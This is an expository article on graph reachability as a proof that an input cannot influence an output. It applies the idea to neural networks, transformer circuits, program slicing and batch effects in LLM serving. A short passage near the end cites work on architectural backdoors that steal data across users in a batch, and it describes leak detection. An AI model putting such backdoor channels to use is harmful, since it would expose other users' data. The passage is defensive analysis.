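# Graph reachability as a test of whether an input can influence an output

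## Influence, computational graphs and paths

Graph reachability is a way to find which inputs of a program could affect which outputs. It requires knowledge of the program's structure but no test runs. The graph has a point for every quantity in the program and an arrow from each quantity to whatever the program computes from it. Changing an input can change an output only if a chain of arrows leads from one to the other, and even then it may not. *Abstract Semantic Dependency* (Cousot, 2019) lists uses for dependency analysis in compilers, debugging, hardware design and privacy. The method also applies to trained neural networks, because they are programs made of a long, fixed list of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions.

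### Graphs and paths

A computational graph is a directed graph without cycles in which each node is a computed quantity and an edge u → v means that u is an argument of the function computing v. The program's inputs are the nodes with no incoming edges. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024), a review, credits the representation to Wengert (1964) and Griewank (1989). Since the graph has no cycles, its nodes always have a topological order, in which every quantity comes after its arguments. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, describes running a program as filling in the nodes in such an order.

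A path is a chain of edges followed in their direction, and an output is reachable from an input if a path leads from the input to the output. An edge means only that a function takes a certain argument, not that the argument affects the result. For example, the graph of v = 0·u has an edge from u to v even though v is always 0.

We use one small program as the example throughout. It has four inputs, x1 to x4, which can be any real numbers, and two outputs, y and z. ReLU, a common nonlinear step in neural networks, is the function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

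```
a = 2·x1
b = 3·x1 + x4
c = ReLU(x2)
d = ReLU(−c − 1)
y = 3a − 2b + 5d
z = x3 + b
```

The graph has ten nodes and ten edges. Four paths lead from an input to y: x1 → a → y, x1 → b → y, x4 → b → y and x2 → c → d → y. So y is reachable from x1, x2 and x4. It is not reachable from x3, whose only edge goes to z, which has no outgoing edges. A path from x3 cannot continue from z through b to y, because the edge between b and z points to z, and the program does not compute b from z.

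In the formula for y, the term 3a is 6·x1 and −2b is −6·x1 − 2·x4, so x1 cancels. Since c is never negative, −c − 1 is at most −1, and d is zero for every value of x2. The formula therefore reduces to y = −2·x4. Of the three inputs with a path to y, only x4 affects it.

### What influence means

The meaning of "depends" varies in this literature. In the textbook just mentioned, an edge i → j means that "j depends on i", while Cousot reserves the word for cases where a change in one thing changes the other. Here, "influence" means Cousot's stronger notion, adapted to functions with fixed inputs and outputs.

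Let f be the function that the program computes for one output, and let the domain D be the set of input settings under consideration. Input i influences the output on D if D contains two settings s and s′ that differ only in input i (sⱼ = s′ⱼ for every j ≠ i) and give different outputs (f(s) ≠ f(s′)). Input i therefore has no influence on D if f gives the same output for every two settings in D that differ only in input i. A single run of the program cannot show influence or its absence, because the definition compares two runs.

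Whether an input influences an output depends on the domain, so the domain is part of any claim about influence. In the example, x2 influences c on the whole real line, because c is 0 at x2 = −1 and 3 at x2 = 3. On the domain where x2 is at most zero, c is always 0, so x2 has no influence on it. Shrinking a domain cannot create influence, so a proof of no influence on one domain also holds on every subset of it.

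An input can fail to influence the output only because the domain D is too restricted. Suppose D contains only the settings that occur in a dataset, and x3 and x4 are always equal in that dataset. Then no two settings in D differ in x4 alone, so x4 does not influence y on D, even though y = −2·x4. The usual remedy is to give each input its own range and include every combination in D. In the running example, the domain is all combinations of real numbers unless stated otherwise.

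### Derivatives, averages and correlations

Researchers routinely measure several quantities that resemble influence but differ from it, such as the derivative at a point. A non-zero derivative with respect to an input shows that the input influences the output, provided the domain contains a small interval around the point in the direction of that input. A zero derivative at one point establishes very little. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. Its derivative at x = 2 is zero, yet moving x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

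An average effect can mislead in a similar way, because opposite effects can cancel out. In *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2020) consider heart transplants in an invented population of 20 Greek gods and relatives. The transplant would kill 6 of them, save 6 and make no difference to the other 8. Ten would die if everyone were treated, and ten would die if no one were, so the average effect is zero even though the treatment changes the outcome for 12 individuals. They distinguish the hypothesis of no average effect from the "sharp" causal null hypothesis, under which the treatment changes no one's outcome. An input having no influence corresponds to the sharp hypothesis, with input settings in place of individuals.

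Averages can also hide influence that appears on only a few inputs. If a routine returns 1 for a single 12-digit code and 0 for all others, the code influences the output, but its average effect is close to zero, and a tester who tries random codes will almost certainly see no change. This matters for neural networks because most experiments on their internals report averages. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) writes such scores as expectations over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, where an intervention sets a quantity to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the mechanism unchanged. Changing either distribution changes what the score measures.

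Statistical association is further from influence than either of these, since it can be perfect where no path exists. Suppose the temperature in a room determines both x3 and x4, so that the two are always equal. Then y will equal −2·x3 in every record of the program's runs, and the records will show a perfect correlation between x3 and y. Yet changing x3 alone will not change y.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how this confusion enters the tools that explain a model's predictions. Its example is f(x1, x2) = x1, with two binary inputs that are always equal and take each value half the time. The paper divides credit for the output between the inputs using Shapley values, a method from game theory. If the calculation treats x2 as observed, so that learning x2 also reveals x1, then x2 receives half of the credit even though the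 function doesn't use it. If the calculation treats x2 as set from outside, x2 receives no credit.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same thing in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Observational Shapley values still gave body mass index some importance, because it correlates with the inputs the model uses. They think the choice between observational and interventional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They recommend the interventional version for a bank's customer who wants to know what to change to get a loan, but the observational version did better in their simulation for a biologist looking for genes that matter in the world.

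*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts an objection to interventions on single inputs. Aas, Jullum and Løland objected that setting one of several correlated inputs on its own evaluates the model at points that real data never reach. This is a fair concern about how much weight to give the result, but in the terms used here it is a dispute about the domain and does not turn a correlation into an influence. Chen and colleagues also note that a model may still track a sensitive attribute through correlated inputs after developers remove the attribute. The missing path shows that the attribute itself has no influence on the output, but it does not rule out influence from the correlated inputs.

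### Sufficient but not necessary

The central fact about reachability is that if an output is not reachable from an input, the input does not influence it on any domain. This is the no-path guarantee, which the next section proves. A path is therefore necessary for influence, but it is not sufficient, since influence can be absent for other reasons. The four inputs of the example relate to y as follows.

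| Input | Path to y? | Influences y? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | yes | no | its two paths cancel |
| x2 | yes | no | d is a dead unit, always zero |
| x3 | no | no | no path |
| x4 | yes | yes | y = −2·x4 |

The guarantee rules out only one case, in which an input influences an output without having a path to it. For the other output, z = x3 + 3·x1 + x4, reachability happens to match influence exactly. There are paths to z from x1, x3 and x4, and all three influence it.

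A test with this one-sided error is conservative. It may report influence where there is none, but it never misses influence that exists. Cousot calls such a result a "potential" dependency and prefers it for compilation and security, where overlooking a real dependency is the more serious error. He also notes that listing every pair of variables would be correct in this sense. A conservative test is therefore useful only to the extent that it rules pairs out.

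### A transformer as a graph

The size of the graph depends on the network and on how one draws it. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers often use to test their methods, is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and one MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. A graph with one node for each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs, plus one for the input and one for the output scores, has 158 nodes, the count given in *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026).

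The edges are numerous because of the residual stream, a running total to which every component adds its result and from which every later component reads. Each component therefore has an edge to everything downstream of it. An attention head reads the stream in three separate roles (its query, key and value inputs), so an earlier component has three edges into it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) works out the total:

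- 28,512 edges from head to head
- 3,744 between a head and either an MLP or the input
- 78 among the MLPs and the input
- 157 into the output

The sum is 32,491, usually rounded to 32,000. The last item on the list gives every component a direct edge to the output, so the output is reachable from all of them and the test cannot rule out influence from any head or MLP. At this level, the test can only exclude influence that runs backwards through the layers or between heads of the same layer.

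A more detailed graph rules out more possible influences. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each component a separate node at every position in the text, which raises the average count to about 590,000 edges for GPT-2 small on one set of prompts and to more than 25 million for Llama-3-8B. In that graph, attention edges never run from a later position to an earlier one, so reachability shows that a word cannot influence anything the model computes at earlier positions. A coarser graph that merges each component's positions into one node cannot show this. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, leave the level of detail to the researcher but require that the connections accurately represent what the model computes.

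Conmy and colleagues also illustrate why researchers want to rule influences out. Researchers in this field try to explain a behaviour by finding its circuit, the part of the graph responsible for it, and an explanation with 32,000 connections is too large to follow. In one test, the behaviour was completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Their algorithm went through the edges, replaced the value each one carried with its value from a different prompt, and discarded the edge if the model's predictions hardly changed. It kept 68 edges. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) instead used a statistical test to select 1,051 of the 28,512 head-to-head edges. Neither result proves that the remaining edges carry no influence. An edge that falls below a threshold on some prompts may matter on others, and a proof would have to cover the whole domain.

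A designer who needs proof that an input cannot influence an output can sometimes build the network so that no path connects them. In *MADE*, Germain, Gregor and colleagues (2015) wanted a network whose outputs would be valid probabilities for the parts of a data point, each predicted only from the parts before it. If a path led from input 3 to output 3, the network could copy the answer. So they gave every hidden unit a number m, then kept connections from input d only to units with m at least d, and from each unit only to outputs numbered above its m. A path from input d to output d′ then needs a unit with d ≤ m < d′, and no such unit exists when d′ ≤ d. Multiplying the table of input-to-hidden connections by the table of hidden-to-output connections gives the number of paths from each input to each output, which is zero for the forbidden pairs whatever weights the network learns.

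## Why an input with no path to an output cannot influence it

The value of a computed node depends only on its arguments. If a node is not reachable from an input, none of its arguments are reachable from that input either. Changing the input therefore leaves the arguments unchanged, so the node's value does not change.

### The proof

Take a computational graph, an input i, and two settings s and s′ that differ only in input i. The claim is that every node not reachable from i has the same value under both settings. Input i counts as reachable from itself, by a path with no edges, so the claim does not cover it.

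We use induction on the nodes in topological order. Let v be a node not reachable from i, and suppose the claim holds for every node before v.

- If v is an input, it is not input i, so s and s′ give it the same value.
- If v is a computed node, none of its arguments is reachable from i, because a path from i to an argument u would continue along the edge u → v and reach v. The arguments all come before v, so each has the same value under s and s′. The function computing v receives the same arguments both times and returns the same result.

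By induction, the claim holds for every node, including every output. It holds for any two settings that differ only in input i, so i does not influence any output unreachable from it, whatever the domain.

In the running example, the order x1, x2, x3, x4, a, b, c, d, y, z works, and only x3 itself and z are reachable from x3. Suppose x3 changes from 1 to 7 while the other inputs stay at x1 = 2, x2 = 3 and x4 = 4. Then a stays at 4, b at 10, c at 3 and d at 0. These include all the arguments of y, so y stays at 12 − 20 + 0 = −8. The proof does not apply to z, which has x3 as an argument and rises from 11 to 17.

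The proof assumes only that each node function gives equal results for equal arguments. The functions need not be continuous, differentiable, or even known. Replacing 3a by a² in the formula for y, or changing every number in the program, would not affect the argument about x3. For a neural network, the guarantee therefore holds for all weights, before and after training, and for all input values, including untested ones.

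The same proof works when several inputs change at once, provided the output is not reachable from any of them. If inputs individually have no influence for some other reason, changing them together may still change the output. On the earlier domain, where x3 always equals x4, neither input influences y, but changing both together does change y.

Galles and Pearl (1997), in *Axioms of causal relevance*, prove the guarantee from the other end, by substitution. They start with the formula for the output and replace each computed quantity in it by that quantity's own formula. A replacement brings in only the arguments of something already in the formula, so everything that ever appears there has a path to the output. For y the result is

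y = 3·(2·x1) − 2·(3·x1 + x4) + 5·ReLU(−ReLU(x2) − 1)

and x3 does not occur in it.

Their theorem also covers interventions on quantities inside the graph. Setting a node to a chosen value cuts its incoming edges, since its old arguments no longer determine it. If every path from X to Y runs through fixed nodes, no path is left, and X cannot affect Y while those nodes stay fixed. For example, x1 and x4 influence z only through b, so once an experimenter fixes b, only x3 can change z.

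The guarantee can also reveal a mistake in the graph. If changing x3 alone changes y, the graph is missing an edge for a dependency in the real program, perhaps because two parts of the program share memory that the graph leaves out.

### Why the wiring alone cannot clear a reachable input

If a path exists, the input may still have no influence on the output in the program at hand, but it does have influence in some program with the same graph. In one such program, each node on the path after the input returns the value of the node before it, and every other computed node returns a constant, so the output equals the input. For the path x2 → c → d → y, this means c = x2, d = c and y = d, with a, b and z constant. This program has the same edges as the original because a function may ignore some of its arguments.

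We can avoid functions that ignore their arguments by having every computed node return the sum of its arguments instead. Each output is then a sum of inputs, each multiplied by the number of paths from it to that output. In the running example, y becomes 2·x1 + x2 + x4, so every reachable input has influence in the same program.

Galles and Pearl use a logical version of the construction, in which each variable is true or false. They turn the functions along the path into "or" statements, so that forcing X to be true makes Y true. They group all models with the same variables and the same function arguments into a "replacement class", and call an irrelevance stable if it holds in every model of the class. By this definition, the irrelevance of x3 to y is stable, but the irrelevance of x1 and x2 to y is not.

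A test that uses only the graph must give the same answer for every program with that graph. If it reported that a reachable input cannot influence the output, it would be wrong about the copying program and so would not be conservative. Reachability is therefore the most precise conservative test that uses only the graph, and a more precise one has to use the node functions.

Changing the weights and constants of a ReLU network is enough to produce the copying program, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. Setting the weights along the path to 1 and all other weights and constants to 0 carries any positive input to the output. In the running example, changing d = ReLU(−c − 1) to d = ReLU(c) is enough to make x2 influence y. So further training may allow an input to influence the output through a path that previously had no effect, but it cannot create a path that the architecture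 lacks.

Influence also differs from reachability in that it does not always carry along a path. If v is reachable from w and w from x, then v is reachable from x, but Galles and Pearl give an example where x influences w and w influences v, yet x does not influence v. Let x and u each be 0 or 1, let w = x + 2u, and let v be 1 if w is greater than 1 and 0 otherwise. Changing x changes w, and changing w can change v. But changing x only moves w between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, which never changes v. Finding influence at every step of a path therefore does not show that the input influences the output.

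### Finding the paths

A backward search finds all the inputs with a path to a given output. It marks the output, then marks the arguments of each marked node until there are no new nodes to mark. For y it marks a, b and d, then x1, x4 and c, and finally x2, but never x3. The search looks at each edge at most once (here at eight of the ten), so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. A forward search from an input finds all the outputs that input can reach, and its running time grows the same way. Either search is trivial for a computer on GPT-2 small's graph, which has about 32,000 edges.

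Matrix multiplication gives the same answer and also counts the paths. Let A be a matrix with a row and a column for every node, with a 1 in row u and column v if there is an edge u → v, and a 0 otherwise. The entry for u and v in A² counts the two-edge paths from u to v, because it adds up A(u, w)·A(w, v) over every middle node w. Similarly, the k-th power of A counts the paths of k edges. In a graph of N nodes without cycles, no path has more than N − 1 edges, so the sum of the first N − 1 powers counts all paths, and a zero entry for u and v means that there is no path from u to v. In a layered network, where edges only join neighbouring layers, a single product of the layers' matrices is enough. Germain and colleagues used such a product for MADE.

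Lachapelle, Brouillard and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning*, put the sizes of the weights in place of the ones. They wanted to learn a causal graph from data by training a separate neural network for each variable, which predicts it from the others. To read the graph off the trained networks, they had to know which inputs each network could be using. Their connectivity matrix is the product

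C = |W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾| ··· |W⁽²⁾| |W⁽¹⁾|

where W⁽¹⁾ to W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ are the weight matrices of a network with L hidden layers and the bars replace each weight by its absolute value. The entry for output k and input i multiplies the absolute weights along each path from i to k and adds up the results. No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is zero only if every path includes a weight of exactly zero. In that case, output k does not depend on input i.

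Without the absolute values, the test would miss some influences. For example, a network with one input x can compute the absolute value of x by adding two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Its output depends on x, but the ordinary product of the weights is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, whereas the product of absolute weights is 2. The weights of opposite sign cancel in the matrix product but not in the network, because the two ReLUs are never active together.

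The same sums apply to the running example, even though it has no regular layers. From x1 to y, one path contributes 2·3 and the other 3·2.

| Input | Paths to y | Sum with signs | Sum of absolute values | Influences y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 0 | 12 | no |
| x2 | 1 | −5 | 5 | no |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| x4 | 1 | −2 | 2 | yes |

Lachapelle and colleagues suggest reading a path's product loosely as its strength. However, a larger sum doesn't necessarily mean more influence. In the table, x1 has the largest sum but no influence, while the only input that influences y has the smallest sum above zero. The sum is an upper limit on how much y can change when the input changes by 1. ReLU never enlarges a difference between two values, so changing x4 by 1 changes y by at most 2, and changing x1 by 1 changes it by at most 12. If an input's sum is zero, changing that input cannot change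 y.

Training rarely brings a weight to exactly zero, so Lachapelle and colleagues permanently disconnect an input from a network once the corresponding sum falls below 0.0001. The guarantee holds only after the cut, because even a tiny sum allows a tiny influence, or a larger one if the input takes large values.

### Passing sets of inputs through a program

A program can find the inputs that reach each output in one pass by carrying sets of inputs along with its calculation. Each input starts with a set containing only itself, and each computed node receives the union of its arguments' sets. In the running example, a gets {x1}, b gets {x1, x4}, and c and d each get {x2}. The outputs y and z end with {x1, x2, x4} and {x1, x3, x4}, which are the inputs that have a path to each.

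Hill and Dalle (2025), in *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger*, describe software that does this to speed up the calculation of derivatives. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and in many scientific problems nearly all of its entries are zero. Their program, written in the language Julia, replaces each number with a "tracer" that holds the set of inputs for which the derivative may be non-zero. They refine the union slightly. If a node computes γ = φ(α, β), the set of α passes on only if φ has a non-zero derivative with respect to α, and likewise for β. Written with 1[·] for "is non-zero", their rule is

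1[∇γ] ≤ 1[∂₁φ]·1[∇α] ∨ 1[∂₂φ]·1[∇β]

where ∇ collects the derivatives with respect to all inputs and ∨ means "or".

The rule is an inequality because the sets record which derivatives may be non-zero but not how large they are. In the running example, 3a contributes +6 to the derivative of y with respect to x1, and −2b contributes −6. These cancel, so the derivative is zero, but the sets for both terms contain x1, and so does their union. With an equals sign, the rule would imply that the derivative is non-zero.

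Hill and Dalle distinguish two ways to decide whether a function has a non-zero derivative. A global pattern allows for every value the arguments might take, so it is valid at every input. A local pattern uses the values in the current run. Locally, ReLU(x) depends on x only where x is at least zero, so at x2 = 3 the set of d is empty and x2 drops out of the set of y. This happens to be correct, since x2 does not influence y. But at x2 = −1 the set of c is also empty, although c varies with x2 when x2 is positive. So a local pattern does not prove that an input has no influence across a wider domain.

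Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation*, measured how much computation the difference can add. They planned the movements of two robot arms that share a workspace, with constraints built from minima and maxima over many time steps. These can be smoothed with log-sum-exp, which gives every term some weight, or with sparsemax, which gives a weight of exactly zero to all terms below a threshold that depends on the values. They prove that passing sets through the program and combining them by union yields the same sets for both methods, since a union doesn't depend on the values. In a plan of 400 time steps, computing the table of second derivatives took 1,204 products with the global pattern and 63 with the pattern at the current point. They also calculate how far the variables can move before the local pattern might change. Within that distance,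 the local pattern is a proof of no influence, though only on a small domain.

An overestimate does not make the derivatives wrong. In the global pattern for the running example, x2 can affect only y and x3 can affect only z, so the software saves time by changing x2 and x3 together to measure both derivatives, assigning the change in y to x2 and the change in z to x3. In fact x2 has no influence on y, so the pattern contains a false entry, but the software correctly records a zero there. The false entry can only slow the software down, by preventing it from grouping inputs that it could have changed together.

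Suppose the pattern wrongly leaves out the influence of x4 on y. The software may then group x4 with x2, and when it changes both together, y changes at a rate of −2. It records −2 for x2, whose true derivative is 0, and 0 for x4, whose true derivative is −2, without warning the user. To avoid such omissions, Hill and Dalle's global tracers stop with an error when they reach an ordinary if-else branch, because following only one side could leave inputs out.

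The savings can be large. In a simulated chemical reaction with 73,728 inputs and as many outputs, 99.99% of the entries were zero, and ten groups covered all the inputs. Finding the pattern took 0.24 seconds, compared with 7.2 seconds for the earlier Julia software. *ExaModels.jl* (2026), a paper on optimisation software for graphics processors, lists sparse-derivative routines for the Python libraries JAX and PyTorch, although Hill and Dalle wrote that Python lacked such tools.

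These patterns describe derivatives, so they can omit an input that influences the output. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, and Hill and Dalle's rule drops any input that passes only through a rounding step. But changing an input from 0.2 to 0.9 changes its rounded value from 0 to 1. A test of influence has to keep such an input in the set, as the plain union does.

Engineers often have to work with programs whose code they cannot inspect. *NaN-Propagation* (Sharpe, 2025) tests for dependence in such programs by replacing one input with NaN ("not a number"), the value computers return for undefined results, and checking which outputs become NaN. This works because almost any calculation with a NaN in it returns NaN. The usual method estimates derivatives at one point and treats a zero derivative as independence, so at x = 0 it misses that x² depends on x. The NaN test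 detects that dependence, but it also marks x − x as dependent on x. On a model of an aircraft wing's weight with 38 inputs, it found dozens of dependencies that the usual method had missed. The test follows only the branches that the program takes on that run, and it can miss a dependency if the program replaces a NaN with an ordinary number.

### Programs with branches and loops

Ordinary programs determine as they run which statements to execute and how often. A graph of such a program needs data edges, from a statement that sets a variable to one that uses it, and control edges, from a test to the statements whose execution it controls. Programmers use this graph for slicing, which finds every statement that may affect a chosen point in the program. *A unifying theory of control dependence* (Danicic, Barraclough and colleagues, 2011) traces the idea to the Dennings' work on secure information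 flow in the 1970s and to Weiser, who expressed it in terms of graphs. Ottenstein and Ottenstein then turned slicing into a reachability problem.

In *A Formal Model of Program Dependences*, Podgurski and Clarke (1990) call a chain of data and control edges a syntactic dependence. A semantic dependence exists if what one statement computes can affect the behaviour of another in some program with the same flow graph. They proved that syntactic dependence is necessary for semantic dependence but not sufficient. The theorem has two versions because a statement can also affect a later one by keeping the program in an endless loop, so that the later one never runs. The graph needs additional control edges (their "weak" dependence) to cover such effects. The narrower "strong" dependence is enough for effects that show up within a finite part of a run.

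The second half of their result may seem to conflict with the copying construction, which gives influence to any input with a path. A loop shows how a path can fail for every choice of functions:

```
while more(n):
    if test(flag):
        store = f(secret)
    else:
        result = g(store)
    n = step(n)
```

The graph has a path from secret through store to result because it allows one pass of the loop to write to store and a later pass to read it. But nothing in the loop changes flag, so the test has the same outcome on every pass. In any run, the program therefore either only writes to store or only reads it, and secret cannot influence result, whatever functions replace f, g and the others. The copying construction does not apply because the path joins statements that never run in the same execution. A graph of any single run, with one node for each executed step, has no path from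 secret to result.

The no-path guarantee also holds for programs with loops. Wasserrab and Lohner (2010), in *Proving Information Flow Noninterference by Reusing a Machine-Checked Correctness Proof for Slicing*, proved it for a security property called noninterference. They divide a program's variables into secret and public. The program is noninterferent if any two finished runs that start with the same public values also end with the same public values, whatever the secrets were. They add a node at the start that sets all the secret variables and a node at the end that reads all the public ones. If the slice for the end node does not contain the start node, the program is noninterferent.

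A program with loops has no topological order of statements, so Wasserrab and Lohner use induction on the steps of a run instead. They replace every statement outside the slice with one that does nothing, which does not change the public results. They then show that two runs of this reduced program take the same steps and agree, at each step, on every value that can still affect those results. The whole argument was checked in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, with 19,200 lines for the general slicing framework and only 1,400 more for the proof of noninterference. They applied it to a small teaching language and to bytecode for a large subset of Java. Their definition of noninterference covers only runs that finish, so it does not cover a secret that determines whether the program stops.

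Their main example also shows that the result depends on which paths the search may follow. A program uses one procedure, swap, to exchange two secret values in one branch and two public values in another. In a plain graph, a path can enter swap from the call with the secret values and return to the call with the public values, so a simple search reports a possible leak. No real run can follow that path, because a procedure always returns to the place that called it. Wasserrab and Lohner use an algorithm by Horwitz, Reps and Binkley that follows only paths with matching calls and returns, and it finds no leak in the program.

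Even this more careful search rejects some secure programs. Wasserrab and Lohner mention two, which Darvas and colleagues proved secure by reasoning about what the statements compute. One copies a secret h into a public variable l and then subtracts h from l, so l always ends at zero. The other copies h into l inside a branch whose condition is always false. No general method can recognise all such cases, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether an existing path carries influence.

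## What the graph must contain for the guarantee to hold

The programs at the end of the last section were false alarms, in which the graph had a path but no influence passed along it. A missed influence is more serious, and it can happen only if the graph does not match the situation. The proof compares two runs that differ in a single input and assumes that every value is determined by its arguments in the graph. For the proof to apply, a real system has to meet four conditions: the graph must have an edge for every channel, it must cover the whole period in question, it must describe the computation that actually runs, and it must be possible to change one input without changing another.

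### Branches and loops

Cousot gives a short program in which the influence runs through a test:

```
y = 1
if x == 0:
    y = x
```

The program ends with y = 0 if x is 0 and with y = 1 otherwise, so x influences y. The assignment y = x runs only when x is 0, so replacing it with y = 0 would not change the result. But there would then be no data edge from x to y, and a reachability test on a graph with only data edges would wrongly conclude that x cannot influence y. The graph therefore also needs a control edge from the test of x to the assignment.

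Loops raise the question of what counts as an output. Cousot considers a loop that subtracts 1 from x for as long as x is positive. The loop doesn't involve another variable y, but its running time reveals something about x. If the loop subtracted nothing, it would run forever whenever x was positive, and Podgurski and Clarke's weak dependence covers that case. Cousot follows the tradition in compiler research and leaves running time out of his definition of dependency, but he notes that it may count as a leak in security. To cover running time, we can add an output node for it, with an edge from every loop test. In this example, x reaches the new node but still does not reach y.

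### Requests that share a batch

A server running a language model collects requests from many users into a batch, represents them as the rows of a matrix, and multiplies all the rows by the same weights. In exact arithmetic, each row of the product depends only on the weights and the matching row of the input. A graph with separate nodes for each user's row therefore has no path from one user's request to another user's answer.

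On real hardware, there is a path from the number of rows processed together to the results for a single row. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, demonstrates this by multiplying a row of 4,096 numbers by a matrix, once alone and once as the first of 2,048 rows. Each result is a sum of 4,096 products of up to a million, and the results for that row differed by up to 1,669.25. Repeating either calculation gives the same results, so the difference is not random.

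The difference comes from rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When there are many rows, a kernel (the routine that carries out an operation on a graphics processor) can add up each row on a single core. When there are few, this would leave cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts, which changes the order. The batch size is therefore an input to every sum, although it does not appear in the model's formulas. The missing edges lead from the other requests to the batch size, then to the order of the additions, and then to the answer.

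The lab also measured the effect on whole answers by giving Qwen3-235B, an open-weight language model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of these kernels took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26.

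Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each text alone, then alone again as a control, and then in a batch of 32. Batching changed the top token in 62 of 32,640 next-token predictions by a small Qwen model, while rerunning the text alone changed none. In all 62 cases, the scores of the two leading tokens were less than 0.05 apart.

In the same study, the effect sometimes disappeared by coincidence. With texts of 256 tokens, batching changed the gap between the two leading scores in more than half of the predictions, but with texts of 512 tokens it changed the gap in none of them, at any of three batch sizes. Someone who tested only the longer texts would have wrongly concluded that requests cannot affect each other.

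Past requests can also affect the output, because servers store intermediate results for the beginnings of earlier requests and reuse them when a new request starts the same way. Reusing these results changes how many tokens the server processes together, which changes how it groups the additions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) names this cache, together with batching, as a reason the serving program SGLang gives varying answers at temperature zero.

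*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to close these channels. It represents the kernel-selection code as a dependence graph that includes control edges. For the attention kernel of one large model, the graph has 8,076 values and 26 final choices, three of which depend on the batch. A solver looks for the smallest set of values that, when replaced with constants, blocks every path from the batch to a choice. For this kernel, three constants are enough.

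Without this fix, changing the server's load altered the text of 790 of one model's 1,319 answers to maths problems, and the final result of 33. With it, the text no longer depended on the load as long as the constants stayed the same. Serving took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as usual, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of two common serving programs. The graph covers only the selection of kernels, so users have to supply kernels that are themselves unaffected by the batch. Xin and colleagues tested the whole system by comparing output bits, which is not a proof.

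Loss of speed has limited the use of such fixes. In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) described deterministic inference as largely confined to debugging and verification and suggested that the slowdown might be why. By June, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, described batch-invariant kernels for training and inference with little loss of speed.

### Channels that carry other users' content

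The rounding differences that Thinking Machines Lab measured come from the size of the batch, not from the wording of the other requests in it. With batch normalisation, the values of the other examples also matter during training, because the network subtracts the batch's mean from each value and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Suppose four examples have the values 1, 1, 3 and 3. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the first example's value becomes −1. If the second example's value changes from 1 to 3, the first example's value becomes about −1.73 instead. After training, the network normally uses stored averages, which removes the path from one example to another.

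Mixture-of-experts models can create a similar path. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. To keep the load even, designers may limit how many tokens an expert can take from each batch. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) sets the limit at

B = round(k·N·P·C / E)

where N is the number of images in the batch, P the number of tokens per image, k the number of experts per token, E the number of experts and C a factor for slack. Tokens beyond the limit skip the expert.

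The same formula works for text. With two requests of four tokens each, one expert per token, four experts and C = 1, each expert takes two tokens. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes a router that assigns tokens in batch order. If the router sends two of the first request's tokens to an expert, that expert has no room for a token from the second request, but it would have room if the first request were worded differently and only one of its tokens went there. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues therefore call such models deterministic for a batch but not for a single sequence in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023).

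*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) presents a program that searches for such paths by labelling each user's input and passing the labels through the model's graph. Of 1,680 publicly available model files, it proved that 361 keep users' data separate and found leaks in 269. The leaks came from an operation that compresses numbers to 8 bits. The operation sets its scale from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so one user's extreme value changes the rounding of everyone else's numbers. Xin and colleagues list a similar 8-bit format among the cases their method does not yet cover.

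Each of the 361 proofs holds for one fixed set of input sizes and does not cover timing. The checker works on the model's graph, where matrix multiplication keeps the rows separate, so it cannot detect the rounding differences that Thinking Machines Lab measured. Ruling out influence between users would require a graph of the kernels as well.

### The whole period in question

A graph of a single run cannot show effects that pass from one run to the next. In the running example, x3 has no path to y. Now suppose the program runs twice, and the z from the first run becomes x4 in the second. Since y = −2·x4, the second y is −2 times the first z, or

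y′ = −2·(x3 + 3·x1 + x4)

where the inputs on the right are those of the first run. So x3 influences the second y, and so does x1, whose two paths to y cancel within a single run.

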